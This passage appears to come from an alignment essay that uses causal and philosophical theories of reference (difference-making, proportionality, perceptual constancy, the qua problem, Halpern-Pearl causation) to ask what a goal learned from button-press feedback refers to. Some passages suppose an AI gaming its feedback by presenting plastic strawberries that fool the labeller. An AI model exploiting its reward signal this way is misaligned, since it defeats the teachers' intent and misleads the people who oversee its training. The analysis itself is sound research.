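| T7 | B raises the probability of C by the largest amount | Yes | No | No |
| T8 | C raises the probability of B by the largest amount | Yes | No | No |

T3 and T4 are equivalent, because if B raises the probability of C then C raises the probability of B. That leaves seven distinct theories. Joining two or more of them with "and" gives 120 hybrids, and joining them with "or" gives another 120. None of these 240 hybrids solves the hard problem.

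The key step in the proof resembles the product derived above. Let M be the middle cause and N the next link after it. Then

P(B | M) − P(B) = [P(N | M) − P(N)] / [1 − P(N)] × [P(B | N) − P(B)]

The fraction is less than 1 unless M guarantees N, so M raises the probability of B by less than N does. Suppose User1 shows a strawberry in half the trials, and let M be the strawberry and N the judgement. The judgement raises the probability of a press by 0.47. The fraction is 0.86, so the strawberry raises that probability by only 0.40. This is enough to defeat T2, T6 and T8.

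For T7, Roche and Sober prove a little more, namely that B is more probable with N than with M, and less probable without N than without M. Together, these inequalities imply that P(B | N) − P(B | not N) is larger than P(B | M) − P(B | not M), so under the difference-making rule the later link always makes the bigger difference.

T5 passes the distality test because it compares causes by their probability given the mental state, which favors causes that are common anyway. In Roche and Sober's example, that probability is 0.676 for the middle cause, 0.637 for the distal cause and 0.632 for the proximal one. Favoring common causes also makes T5 fail the disjunction test, since "dog or fox" is more probable than "dog" given the thought whenever foxes sometimes trigger it.

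T5 is little help with the strawberry. If half the trials have a strawberry, the probability given a press is 0.88 for the strawberry and 0.99 for the judgement. With the link strengths above, T5 selects the strawberry only if it is on the pedestal in more than about 99.4% of trials, and a training set like that would contain almost no negative examples.

Roche and Sober found one theory, T11, that passes both tests. On T11, the content is the C that maximizes P(C | B)² − P(C)². They call the formula strange-looking and ask why anyone should square the probabilities instead of cubing them. T11 also fails a slightly harder disjunction test, in which X and Y both raise the probability of the mental state, as strawberries and convincing lookalikes both raise the probability of a press. The score for "X or Y" is then the sum of the two separate scores plus another positive amount, so T11 always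 selects the disjunction over X or Y alone.

Two more familiar statistical measures, the correlation coefficient and mutual information, also fail the distality test. Roche and Sober leave open whether a purely probabilistic theory could work, and T11 gives them some reason to keep looking. But their tests are so weak that passing them is little evidence for a theory, although failing one is enough to reject it.

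### Which versions of the rule this rules out

In an unconfounded chain of yes-or-no variables, the probabilistic version of the difference-making rule amounts to T3/T4, which fails because it accepts every link. Choosing the link that makes the biggest difference fails because it accepts only the last one. Requiring the cause to guarantee the press is T2, which no link in our noisy chain satisfies.

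The proof relies on screening off, so it would only partly apply if the strawberry affected User2 by two separate routes. If she could smell the strawberry as well as see it, the image would no longer screen off the strawberry from her judgement, and the strawberry could make a bigger difference than the image. But the judgement would still make a bigger difference than the strawberry, because both routes pass through it.

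The proof also doesn't cover variables with more than two values, but a short argument does. The chance of a press given a strawberry is a weighted average of the chances given each image the strawberry might produce, so it can't lie outside the range of those chances. The same is true of the chance of a press without a strawberry. So some pair of images always makes at least as big a difference as the strawberry does.

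Roche and Sober don't rule out rules that use something besides probabilities. For example, a designer could require the referent to be outside User2's body. But several well-known theories of this kind have the same problem.

Jerry Fodor's theory uses the way causal laws depend on each other to determine what a thought is about. Foxes cause "dog" thoughts only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped causing them, foxes would stop too. Dogs would still cause them even if foxes didn't. Fodor concludes from this one-way dependence that the thought is about dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the same test can select the retinal image instead. Suppose, unrealistically, that all dogs produce the same retinal image. If we changed how dogs look, they would no longer cause the thought, but the old image still would. If that image stopped causing the thought, dogs would stop causing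 it too. If we allow many different images, there may be no single law on which all the others depend, in which case the theory gives the thought no content.

Other theories appeal to what a mechanism is for. Certain cells in a toad's brain fire when a worm goes past. Karen Neander holds that they represent the worm, or some of its visible features, because evolution selected the mechanism for responding to such things. But the toad responds to worms *by* responding to patterns of light on its retina. According to Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Neander accepts that a system selected for doing one thing by doing another was selected for both.

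Neander therefore adds a preference for the more distal candidate. If Q carries information about C but C doesn't carry information about Q, the content is C. This preference can select a cause too far upstream. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, describes a counterexample from Peter Schulte (2018). An insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads have evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. Neander's preference allows the toad's visual state to be about potassium, although Neander thinks such states should be about visible surfaces. In the strawberry chain, a similar preference could select the supermarket or the farm instead of the pedestal.

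The teachers' purpose might also settle what the learned goal refers to, since User1 and User2 mean to teach the AI about strawberries. Philosophers who want to explain meaning in purely physical terms can't appeal to a teacher's intentions, because an intention already has a meaning. A designer can, but then User2's intention determines the referent rather than the causal rule, and the AI still needs some way to find out what she meant.

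### Does perceptual constancy help?

User2 can recognise a strawberry from many angles and in many kinds of light. She still presses the button if we swap one of these views for another, but she usually doesn't if we take the strawberry away. So it seems that the strawberry makes a difference to whether she presses the button, and the particular image doesn't.

Dretske used this idea in a 1981 book, which the philosophy blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes at length. Dretske asks why we hear the doorbell rather than the button outside or the vibration of our own eardrums. The button is the easier case. If someone short-circuits the wires so that the bell rings at random, our experience still carries information about the bell but not about the button. The information it normally carries about the button therefore depends on the connection between button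 and bell, while its information about the bell does not.

Dretske saw that the same reasoning seems to favor the eardrum over the bell. His answer is *perceptual constancy*, the tendency of things to look much the same size, shape and colour to us even when the stimulation of our senses changes a great deal. On this view, our experience follows the object rather than the state of our receptors.

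Schulte builds a theory on this idea. According to Garson, Schulte holds that a perceptual state can be about a distal object only if a constancy mechanism produces that state. In toads, for example, the same cells respond to an object one centimetre high whether it is far away and its image on the retina spans 2 degrees, or close and its image spans 32 degrees. The object is present each time, even though no single retinal pattern is.

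Balthazar notes that this works only if the retinal patterns actually varied while evolution was shaping the mechanism; an ability to cope with variation that never occurred isn't enough. In training, if the camera and lamp never move and User1 always puts the same strawberry in the same position, one image accompanies almost every positive example. Moving the camera and changing the light would at least rule that image out.

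It wouldn't rule out "some strawberry-like image". In List and Menzies's drug example, a particular image corresponds to "exactly 150 mg", which is too specific, and "some strawberry-like image" corresponds to "at least 150 mg", which fits perfectly. The variable I has meant "some strawberry-like image" from the start, so variation among the images doesn't reduce its difference of 0.94. Suppose a strawberry-like image comes in ten equally common views, User2 responds to them all alike, and half the trials have a strawberry. Given a press, the strawberry has a probability of 0.88, which is higher than the roughly 0.10 for each view but lower than the 0.97 for "one of the ten views".

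In a comment on *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, Dan Ryder objects that a list of all the receptor states that trigger a thought is at least as reliably linked to the thought as the object is. Schulte answers that the content is the most *natural* cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. Garson thinks this gives the right result but is ad hoc. Ryder argues that some concepts really are disjunctive, such as jade, which covers two different minerals, and that there is no objective line between disjunctive and non-disjunctive contents.

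Balthazar's objection is more fundamental because it removes the need for a list. For example, a white surface might sit next to a grey one that reflects half as much light. In bright light they send 6 and 3 units to the eye, and in dim light 3 and 1.5. A simple visual system could keep the colours constant by treating whatever sends the most light as white. Its output would stay the same because a relation within the incoming light stays the same, and that relation is just as proximal as the individual brightness levels.

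The relation can also fail to match the colour. If the white surface is in dim light and the grey one in bright light, they might send 3 and 4.5 units, and the system would treat the grey surface as white. Balthazar thinks many real constancy mechanisms work on the same general principle but use more complicated features of the stimulus. A good plastic strawberry will also produce whatever image feature User2's visual system uses to recognise strawberries.

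Schulte could still reply that the distal property is more natural than a complicated relation in the light. Balthazar argues that this is doubtful for colour, because a surface's colour depends on equally complicated relations between the energy levels of its electrons. The reply seems more plausible for strawberries than for colours, because strawberries are a biological kind. But then naturalness is what selects the fruit, and the AI needs to represent the world in a way that makes fruit count as more natural than images of fruit.

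Dretske later gave a different answer to the problem of lists, and Garson prefers it. Suppose a kangaroo rat detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can learn to detect them by smell as well. Because the list of triggers keeps growing, no finite list gives the content of its "snake" state over time, but the snake itself does. Ryder doubts that the content must stay the same, since learning often changes concepts, as when a student first separates mass from weight. Even if it must, the content could be the longest list the animal ever reaches.

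Even if Dretske is right, his point applies only to links where many alternatives lead to one result. If User2 learned to recognise strawberries in infrared pictures, more images could lead her to press the button, but each would still do so through her judgement. The judgement is therefore as constant as the strawberry and closer to the button. In the philosophical debate, the judgement isn't a rival to the strawberry because it is the state whose content we want to explain. A designer could do the same by treating User2's judgement as the observation O and the press merely as evidence of it. The rule doesn't allow O to be its own referent, so the strawberry's remaining rival would be the image.

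### Requiring feedback to vary with the scene

A single yes-or-no contrast gives the rule little information, and Lewis's account of vision suggests using many contrasts. *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (Lewis 1980) asks how seeing differs from having a hallucination that happens to match the scene. In one case, electrodes in a blind person's brain produce the experience of a particular landscape whenever a light meter registers enough light. By chance, the landscape in front of the person is just like the one experienced. The scene causes a matching experience, but the person doesn't see the scene, because any other bright scene would have caused the same experience.

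A prosthetic eye made from a camera, a computer and electrodes is different. Lewis thinks that it would let its owner see, even if a loose wire meant that it worked only once. What matters is how the experience would have varied. Lewis requires a large class of alternative scenes, divided into many subclasses, such that

- any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and
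- scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences.

The requirement can be met to different degrees, since the class can be larger or smaller and the match better or worse. A backup cause can also keep it from being met. According to Lewis, even someone whose eyes work perfectly doesn't see if a censor stands ready to produce the same experience whatever the scene.

User2's button is a lot like the light meter. It has only two states, so it can divide scenes into only two classes. If User2 typed what she saw instead, the AI could learn that pears lead to "pear" and scarves lead to "scarf". This kind of feedback would rule out crude triggers, such as anything red on the pedestal.

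But it wouldn't favor the strawberry over the image, because User2's words would vary with the images at least as closely as with the objects. Lewis also allows two scenes to cause the same experience if they differ only in ways nobody can see, so a strawberry and a perfect plastic copy could belong to the same subclass.

A more basic difficulty is that Lewis's requirement assumes the experience already has a content. An experience matches a scene if its content is correct, and its content is roughly the content of the belief it tends to produce. Lewis can take for granted that these beliefs are about the scene, but we are still trying to establish what a learned goal is about.

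### Does simplicity favor the strawberry?

A method that accepts a worse fit in return for a simpler hypothesis might favor the distal cause. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, try this with the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), a standard way to estimate how well a statistical model will predict new data. A model M scores

AIC(M) = log P(data | M with its best-fitting parameters) − k

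where the logarithm is natural and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Higher scores are better.

In one example, a frog has a neural state that occurs when flies go past. One model treats flies as the cause and uses one parameter, while another treats ten different retinal states as causes and uses a parameter for each. Suppose the data have a probability of 1/10 under the fly model and 9/10 under the retinal model. The fly model still scores higher, at about −3.3 compared with −10.1, because it has fewer parameters, so the rule selects the distal cause despite its worse fit.

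This result depends on giving each retinal state its own parameter. In a footnote, Roche and Sober consider a model in which all ten states raise the probability of the neural state by the same amount. That model needs only one parameter, scores about −1.1 and beats the fly model. Treating the ten retinal states alike corresponds to using "some strawberry-like image" as the cause in the strawberry example.

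Roche and Sober reply that different retinal states often raise the probability by quite different amounts, and they cite size and shape constancy as evidence. It is hard to see how constancy supports this, because the better User2 is at recognising strawberries from every angle, the more equal the ten amounts should be and the better the one-parameter model should do.

A fixed penalty also matters less as the data grow. With the strawberry chain's probabilities and a strawberry in half the trials, predicting presses from images gains about 0.19 in log-probability per trial over predicting them from strawberries. Nine extra parameters add a nine-point penalty, so even the ten-parameter model of the images should score higher than the strawberry model within about fifty trials. User2's judgement is a single yes-or-no variable, as simple as the strawberry for these purposes, and it predicts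 the presses better from the start.

Roche and Sober ask what counts as evidence that a state is about flies, not what makes it about flies. Their argument is also limited because AIC estimates predictive accuracy, and a false model can predict better than a true one.

The same paper contains an evolutionary argument that bears more directly on training. One frog believes only that each small dark object is a "fly or pellet", so it is never wrong, and it eats them all. Another frog tries to tell flies from pellets and sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose pellets are five times as common as flies, and eating a pellet does forty times as much harm as eating a fly does good. The second frog then does better on average, even if it mistakes each for the other 99% of the time, because it leaves a few pellets alone.

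Every pellet the frog eats leaves it worse off, whether or not it can tell pellets from food. In strawberry training, the AI isn't penalized for a plastic strawberry that fools User2, because the label is still positive. To penalize the AI, someone would have to cut the fruit open and change the label if it was plastic.

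## How broad the referent is: contrasts, level of detail and lookalikes

Suppose a designer stipulates that the goal is about the object on the pedestal, not about images, judgements or buttons. This still leaves open how broadly to describe the object. A supermarket strawberry is a ripe strawberry, a strawberry, a piece of fruit, a red thing and a thing that looks like a strawberry. An AI that aims at fruit might put out a pear, and an AI that aims at things that look like strawberries might mould one from plastic.

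Here the difference-making rule can use proportionality, the kind of fit that List and Menzies's two conditions require. The idea goes back to Stephen Yablo.

### Scarlet or red?

Yablo also imagines a pigeon, Sophie, that pecks at red things. If someone shows her a scarlet tile and she pecks it, does she peck because the tile is scarlet or because it is red?

*Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the main theories, sets out Yablo's definitions. They use a counterfactual kind of screening off, different from the probabilistic kind in the strawberry chain. Here c screens off c* from an effect e if e would still have happened had c happened without c*. Then:

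- c is *enough* for e if c screens off every more specific version of c from e.
- c is *required* for e if no more general version of c screens off c from e.
- c is *proportional* to e if it is both enough and required.

If the tile had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so "red" screens off "scarlet", and "scarlet" is not required. If the tile had been some colour other than red, she wouldn't have pecked, so "coloured" is not enough. "Red" is both required and enough, which makes it the proportional cause. McDonnell's *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* (2017) compares Sophie with Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things. For Alice, "red" isn't enough, and the proportional cause is "scarlet".

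James Woodward's version applies to variables. McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* quotes a 2010 definition by Woodward, under which the cause variable should convey accurate information about when each state of the effect will occur, and no other information. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets this ideal, because every change in it changes whether Sophie pecks. A variable that lists every shade fails because some changes in it, such as from taupe to cyan, don't affect whether she pecks.

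When there are no lookalikes, both versions give sensible answers about the strawberry. "Strawberry of User1's usual brand" is too specific, because User2 would also press for another brand. "Fruit" is too general, because she wouldn't press for a pear.

### When a lookalike is possible

Now suppose User1 could also have put out a convincing plastic strawberry. "Strawberry or convincing lookalike" is a more general description than "strawberry". If the pedestal had fit this description without holding a real strawberry, it would have held a plastic one, and User2 would still have pressed. So the general description screens off "strawberry", just as "red" screens off "scarlet", and the proportional cause of the press is "strawberry or convincing lookalike".

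This is the disjunction problem again, and on a probabilistic version of proportionality, a few lookalikes are enough to cause it. Suppose that the earlier 1,000 training trials, which included one slip, consisted of 497 with real strawberries, three with plastic ones, and 500 with a scarf or an empty pedestal.

| Description of the object | Presses when it applies | Presses when it doesn't | Difference |
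|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 497 of 497 | 4 of 503 | 99.2 points |
| Strawberry or convincing lookalike | 500 of 500 | 1 of 500 | 99.8 points |

The gap is tiny in training. If the AI later adds 500 trials of its own with plastic strawberries, the difference the strawberry makes falls to about 50 points, while the other difference stays at 99.8.

Some machine-learning methods have the same tendency built in. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* points out that proportionality is implicit in causal feature learning, which constructs variables by grouping low-level states that have the same effect. A learner that used this method to explain button presses would put real and plastic strawberries in one group.

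The list also extends beyond plastic strawberries. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* covers the objections and repeats Laura Franklin-Hall's example, in which the pigeon would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. The most general cause that suffices for the peck is then a list of everything that would produce one. For the button, that list includes strawberries, pictures and robots, which is again "whatever makes the button go down". Stipulating that the goal concerns the pedestal removes the robot from the list, but not the plastic strawberry, which is on the pedestal.

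### Is the lookalike category unnatural?

Yablo's own answer was to trade off proportionality against *naturalness*, which is roughly how well a category matches real divisions in the world. One measure of naturalness, from Lewis, is the length of a category's definition in the vocabulary of fundamental physics. Vaassen's *Halfway Proportionality* (2022) mentions others, such as whether the category plays a role in scientific explanations.

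In Vaassen's example, Dougie wears a hat on weekdays. One Friday, Dougie checks the calendar and puts on a hat. "The calendar said Friday, or a burglar forced Dougie to wear a hat at gunpoint" is more general than "the calendar said Friday", and either is enough for Dougie to wear a hat. But the more general condition explains very little besides the hat, whereas the specific one also explains Dougie's good mood and trip to the liquor store.

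That seems a good reason to ignore the burglar. The plastic strawberry is harder to dismiss, because we can replace the list "strawberry or convincing lookalike" with a single description, "thing that looks like a strawberry". This description covers the same objects and explains why wax fruit sells, why a toddler bites a fridge magnet, and why User2 presses.

Rubenstein (2024), in *Cohesive proportionality*, proposes replacing naturalness, which he argues is the wrong tool, with *cohesion*. Properties such as colours form a space in which similar ones lie close together, and a cohesive property occupies one connected region of its space. Red is cohesive, but "red or green" is not, because it occupies two separate regions. "Red target or tickled chin" is not cohesive either, because it doesn't belong to any single space. On this account, a cause should be as general as it can be while remaining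 cohesive.

A property can be natural without being cohesive. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red things and green things, and physicists discover that all and only those things reflect a special kind of photon. "Red or green" would turn out to be more natural than anyone thought, but Rubenstein doesn't think this would make it a better cause of the pecking. The pigeon's visual system responds to colour, not to kinds of photon, so the cohesion that matters is cohesion in the space of colours.

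This reasoning counts against "strawberry" as the referent. User2 responds to shape, colour and texture, not species. Real strawberries and good plastic ones are close together in one connected region of a space of visible appearances, and far apart only in a space of biological kinds. If the perceiver's sensitivities determine which space matters, "looks like a strawberry" is both cohesive and more general than "strawberry", so it is the better cause.

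Two other proposals in the same survey have a similar problem. Michael Strevens applies cohesion to the process that leads from cause to effect, but a plastic strawberry leads to a press by the same process as a real one. Woodward would give separate variables to factors that work through distinct pathways. This separates a red target from a tickled chin, but not a real strawberry from a plastic one, because light from both takes the same path through User2's eyes and brain.

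A further example in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* suggests that the strawberry might not deserve to win. A coin makes a certain sound when it hits the floor because of its size and shape. Its monetary value goes reliably with its size and shape, so the sound depends on the value too, in the sense that a coin of another value would have sounded different. Yet the value seems to do no causal work. Likewise, User2 presses because of how the object looks, and its species usually goes with its looks. A theory strict enough to exclude the coin's value might exclude the species as well. (The comparison isn't perfect, since a strawberry's genes help to cause its shape. But then the species is a more distal cause than the surface, and we are back to choosing a link.)

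A rule that biological kinds take priority over appearances would suit an AI that supplies a kitchen, but not one that learns to dress shop windows, where a wax strawberry is better than one that rots. User2 might press on the same trials in both cases, so the causes of her presses don't determine whether biology should take priority. The designer has to get that information from somewhere else. Banning all disjunctive causes would also be contentious, because Sartorio accepts some of them in *A good cause* as part of the solution to puzzles about causation.

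### Ordinary causes and the choice of variables

Many critics reject proportionality for reasons unrelated to lookalikes. McDonnell objects that if only proportional causes are causes, everyday causal claims are false. For example, we say that drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death, although another poison would also have killed him, and that the dog's bark woke the baby, although a slammed door would have done so too. McDonnell would keep proportionality as a mark of good explanations but not as a condition on causation.

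A designer who accepts this could still stipulate that learned goals refer to proportional causes, because a rule for reference doesn't have to be a theory of causation. But the examples raise a problem for that rule too. People readily name the hemlock as a cause, though it is narrower than the proportional cause, and User1 would as readily say that the strawberry made User2 press. Once lookalikes exist, ordinary usage is closer to the intended referent than proportionality is.

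Vaassen accommodates such claims with a *halfway* version, which still requires a cause to be enough for its effect but allows that something more general would also be enough. The calendar showing a Friday and the calendar showing a weekday then both cause Dougie to wear his hat. But if Dougie wears boots only on Fridays, the calendar showing a weekday doesn't cause him to wear them, because it isn't enough to make him do so.

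On this halfway version, "strawberry" is a cause of the press again. So are "strawberry of User1's usual brand" and "strawberry or convincing lookalike", while "fruit" still fails. The version therefore limits how broad the referent can be but not how narrow, and plastic strawberries fall within the limit. It may even exclude what the teachers want, because "strawberry" isn't enough for a press if User2 doesn't recognise green, unripe strawberries. The problem of the lamp above the pedestal also returns. User2 wouldn't press for a strawberry in the dark, so "strawberry" fails to screen off "strawberry with the lamp on". Vaassen's answer to such conjunctions, as to the burglar, is that they are unnatural.

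Another worry is that the verdict depends on which variables someone chooses. Franklin-Hall pointed out that a variable with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan" lines up perfectly with Sophie's pecking, which makes scarlet look proportional. McDonald responds that a variable must be *exhaustive*, always taking at least one of its values, and *exclusive*, never taking more than one. Both constraints are relative to the possibilities that count in the situation. If the chip Sophie sees could be any colour, the scarlet-or-cyan variable is not exhaustive. If the chip comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, the variable meets both constraints, and scarlet really is proportional.

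McDonald (2020), in *Strong Proportionality and Causal Claims*, treats the hemlock case similarly. Normally the alternative to drinking hemlock is not drinking it, so drinking it is proportional to dying. But suppose the jailer can afford either hemlock leaves or hemlock milk, and Socrates must take whichever arrives. Then the proportional cause is consuming hemlock, and McDonald thinks this is also what we would naturally say. McDonald describes disjunctive causes as perhaps the most intractable objection to proportionality and argues that the two constraints dissolve it.

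For the strawberry, the constraints make breadth depend on what else could have been on the pedestal:

| Description of the object | If lookalikes aren't possible | If lookalikes are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry of one brand | Too specific | Too specific |
| Strawberry | Proportional | Too specific |
| Thing that looks like a strawberry | Proportional | Proportional |
| Fruit | Too general | Too general |

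If lookalikes aren't possible, "strawberry" and "looks like a strawberry" apply to the same things, so both are proportional causes. If lookalikes are possible, only the appearance is proportional. As long as User2 goes by looks, the strawberry is never the only proportional cause, whichever possibilities we include.

Exclusivity also makes the answer depend on how many objects the pedestal can hold. If it holds only one, a real strawberry excludes a plastic one, so both belong to the same variable and the table applies. If it holds two, they need separate variables. We can then hold the plastic strawberry absent, as McDonald does with eating hemlock, and find that the press does occur exactly when the real one is present. It is hard to believe that the pedestal's size affects what the AI's goal refers to.

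With separate variables, there is also an argument, which Rubenstein adapts from Thomas Blanchard, that "strawberry or lookalike" is too general. A cause is too general if it amounts to a disjunction in which only some parts are relevant, and a part is relevant if changing it alone would have prevented the effect. On an ordinary trial, removing the real strawberry prevents the press, and there is no plastic one to remove, so only the real strawberry is relevant.

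Rubenstein shows that this test excludes too much. "The tile is red" is equivalent to "the tile is red and it's raining in Cambridge, or the tile is red and it isn't raining hard in Cambridge". If it's raining hard in Cambridge, only the first alternative is relevant, so by this test "red" is too general to explain Sophie's peck. We could avoid this result by not counting such mixtures as variables, but the test itself doesn't determine which variables to exclude.

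Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, offers a way to avoid the competition between descriptions of a cause. Suppose a hook can hold up to 20 pounds, and a picture weighing 32 pounds falls off the wall. Proportionality favours "it weighed more than 20 pounds" as the cause. But we can also explain the fall by saying that the picture weighed 32 pounds and that the hook drops anything over 20 pounds. The description of the cause then only has to cover what happened, because a separate generalization covers how the effect depends on it. Hitchcock prefers the ordinary weight variable because it has other uses, such as calculating shipping costs. Woodward agrees that the two-part explanation captures the dependence just as well.

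The idea helps with the plastic strawberry more than any of the others, although Hitchcock isn't discussing reference. Let K be the kind of object on the pedestal. On an ordinary trial K has the value "strawberry", and a separate generalization is that User2 presses for strawberries and convincing lookalikes. If the referent is the value K actually had, it needn't include everything else that would have led to a press, so it excludes plastic strawberries.

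The breadth of the goal then depends on how finely K divides things. Hitchcock's preference for variables that are useful elsewhere gives some guidance, since "strawberry" helps to predict taste, decay and allergic reactions, none of which involves the button. But "ripe strawberry" predicts taste even better, so usefulness alone doesn't determine a single level of detail.

### Who chooses the contrast?

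Shapiro and Sober's *Against proportionality* explains the intuitions about Sophie without proportionality. As Rubenstein presents their argument, the tile's being scarlet rather than cyan caused her to peck, but its being scarlet rather than crimson did not. We prefer "red" to "scarlet" only because we tend to have crimson in mind as the alternative.

But a contrast narrows the referent only if User2 reacts differently to the alternative. A scarf can rule out "some object", and a tomato can rule out "something red". A plastic strawberry that fools her can't rule out "looks like a strawberry", because she reacts to it as she would to a real one.

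Lumping all the alternatives together as "no strawberry" would give one of the mixed contrast classes that Northcott warned about. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, discusses a drug trial in which 20% of patients recover on a placebo, 40% on a moderate dose and 90% on a strong dose. If the patients not on a moderate dose are split evenly between placebo and strong dose, 55% of them recover, so a moderate dose seems to prevent recovery. It seems to promote recovery only if more than five patients get the placebo for every two who get the strong dose. A doctor whose patient can't afford the strong dose should ignore these proportions and compare the moderate dose with no drug.

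The same can happen with the strawberry. Suppose User2 presses for 92% of real strawberries (some are bruised or partly hidden), 99% of glossy plastic ones and 1% of scarves. If plastic strawberries make up more than about 93% of the alternatives, putting out a real strawberry *lowers* the chance of a press.

So the rule needs particular alternatives, and the training examples are the obvious place to get them. Positive examples set a lower limit on breadth, so if User1 shows two brands and User2 presses for both, the goal covers both. If she doesn't press for a raspberry, that negative example sets an upper limit that excludes raspberries. But a plastic strawberry that fools her counts as a positive example, which broadens the goal to include it. If someone corrects the labels, the contrast comes from that person's knowledge.

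Context might supply alternatives that the examples leave out. McDonald thinks listeners fill in the alternative to drinking hemlock from everyday life, using Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. They assume the speaker has mentioned everything relevant, so they don't wonder about other ways to take the poison. Similarly, a human helper wouldn't think of a plastic strawberry unless somebody brought it up. An AI that searches for easy ways to get a press might find it immediately.

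Rubenstein suggests a more objective standard, where the alternatives are those most similar to the actual cause, as crimson is to scarlet. But the most similar alternative to a garden strawberry could be a wild strawberry or a plastic copy, again depending on whether we measure similarity by biology or by looks.

A third possibility is that the right level of detail depends on what someone cares about. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, describe a person who wants to avoid lung cancer and thinks only in terms of smoking and not smoking, even though one brand is slightly more dangerous than the others. This person reasonably ignores a detail that does make a difference. The strawberry case needs the opposite, because User1, who plans to eat the strawberry, cares about a detail that makes no difference to the press.

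Woodward's reply to Hitchcock allows for this. When a model includes several effects, the cause may need to be described in finer detail than any one of them requires. For example, the weight threshold that matters is 20 pounds for the hook and 50 for my back. If the model includes the effects of eating the object, real and plastic strawberries need separate values. But the AI's training data record only the press, and User1's plan for lunch is what made eating relevant.

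### The qua problem

Philosophers of language met the same difficulty in the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. On this theory, people can fix what a word refers to by applying it to a sample, and later speakers inherit the reference. Somebody points at an animal and says "tiger". But the animal is also a cat, a mammal and a vertebrate, and its causal connection to the speaker is the same under each description. The causal connection alone therefore doesn't settle whether the speaker is naming the animal *qua* (as) a tiger. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the *qua problem*.

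The strawberry on the pedestal is a sample of this kind, since it is a garden strawberry, a member of the rose family, a plant and an object with a certain look. More samples can rule out only referents that are too narrow. If User1 also shows wild strawberries, the goal can't be about garden strawberries alone, but it could still be about the whole rose family, which includes apples, or about anything with that look.

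One advantage of the causal theory over proportionality is that it can exclude lookalikes that nobody can detect. Putnam argued that the ancient Greek word for gold didn't apply to every metal Archimedes would have taken for gold, but only to metal with the same hidden nature as the samples. By the same reasoning, a goal that User1 fixes with real strawberries excludes plastic ones even if User2 could never tell them apart. This is close to making the referent the actual value of K. It would also make the three plastic strawberries in the training set harmless, provided the goal is fixed by the other 497.

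It still leaves open which hidden nature counts. Devitt and Sterelny answer that whoever names the sample must also have some description in mind, even a rough one such as "kind of animal". Their theory is therefore partly causal and partly descriptive. For the strawberry, the description would have to come from the teachers, who intend to teach the AI about a kind of fruit.

As with the choice of link, a theory of how any thought comes to be about anything would be circular if it relied on that intention. But a designer can use the fact that User1's thoughts are about strawberries without explaining what makes it true.

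The AI still has to find out what the intention is. If User1 types "I mean real strawberries", the message is one more human observation, and User1 would also have typed "real" about a good enough fake. So interpreting the message raises the question of breadth again. If the AI already has a concept of strawberries with the right breadth, it only has to work out which of its concepts User1 means. But this assumes that something else has already solved the qua problem for the AI's concept.

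User1's intention may also be too imprecise to settle some cases. User1 may never have thought about whether a freeze-dried strawberry counts, or one grown from cells in a laboratory. If so, there is no intention about these cases for the AI to discover, and it would do better to ask than to guess.

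## Backup causes, joint causes and absences

An ordinary trial satisfies the difference-making rule because removing the strawberry would prevent the press. Now suppose User1's assistant has a convincing plastic strawberry ready to put out if no real one is available. A real one is available, so the assistant does nothing, and User2 sees the real strawberry and presses. Without it, she would have seen the plastic one and pressed anyway. So the real strawberry made no difference to the press, even though it is the one she saw.

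In a case of *preemption*, one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007) describes an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee while a second poisoner waits in reserve. The victim would have died either way, but we still judge that the assassin's poison caused the death.

Hitchcock's equations for the poisoning carry over to the strawberry. With L for a plastic strawberry on the pedestal, they are:

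- S = 1
- L = 1 − S
- I = 1 if S or L is 1, and 0 otherwise
- J = I
- B = J

Setting S to 0 turns L to 1, and User2 still presses. Setting I or J to 0 still prevents the press. So on this trial the rule drops the strawberry and keeps the image and the judgement, which is the reverse of what the teachers want.

Lewis's theory has an answer, because it counts a chain of dependences as causation. The light travelling from the real strawberry to the camera would not have existed without the strawberry. If that light had somehow vanished on the way, User2 would not have pressed, because the assistant would still have seen the real strawberry in place and done nothing. The press therefore depends on the light, which depends on the strawberry.

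But chains of this kind also link things that don't seem to be cause and effect. In another of Hitchcock's cases, an assassin poisons the coffee, a bodyguard responds with an antidote, and the victim survives. Most people deny that the poison caused the survival, although the poison caused the bodyguard to give the antidote and the antidote caused the survival. Similarly, if a cat knocks the strawberry off the pedestal and User1 puts it back, User2's press depends on what User1 did, which depends on what the cat did, but it would be odd to say that the cat caused User2 to press.

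### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a different repair in 2001. Theirs is a definition of *actual cause*, meaning what caused a particular event on a particular occasion. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In the notation of the difference-making rule, V=v is an actual cause of O=o in background u if three conditions hold:

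> AC1. V=v and O=o both happen in u.
> AC2. There are other variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value v* of V, such that do(V=v*, W=w) gives O a value other than o.
> AC3. No smaller part of V meets AC1 and AC2.

V can be one variable or several, and AC3 excludes any that are unnecessary. For example, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also pass AC2, but AC3 removes the sneeze.

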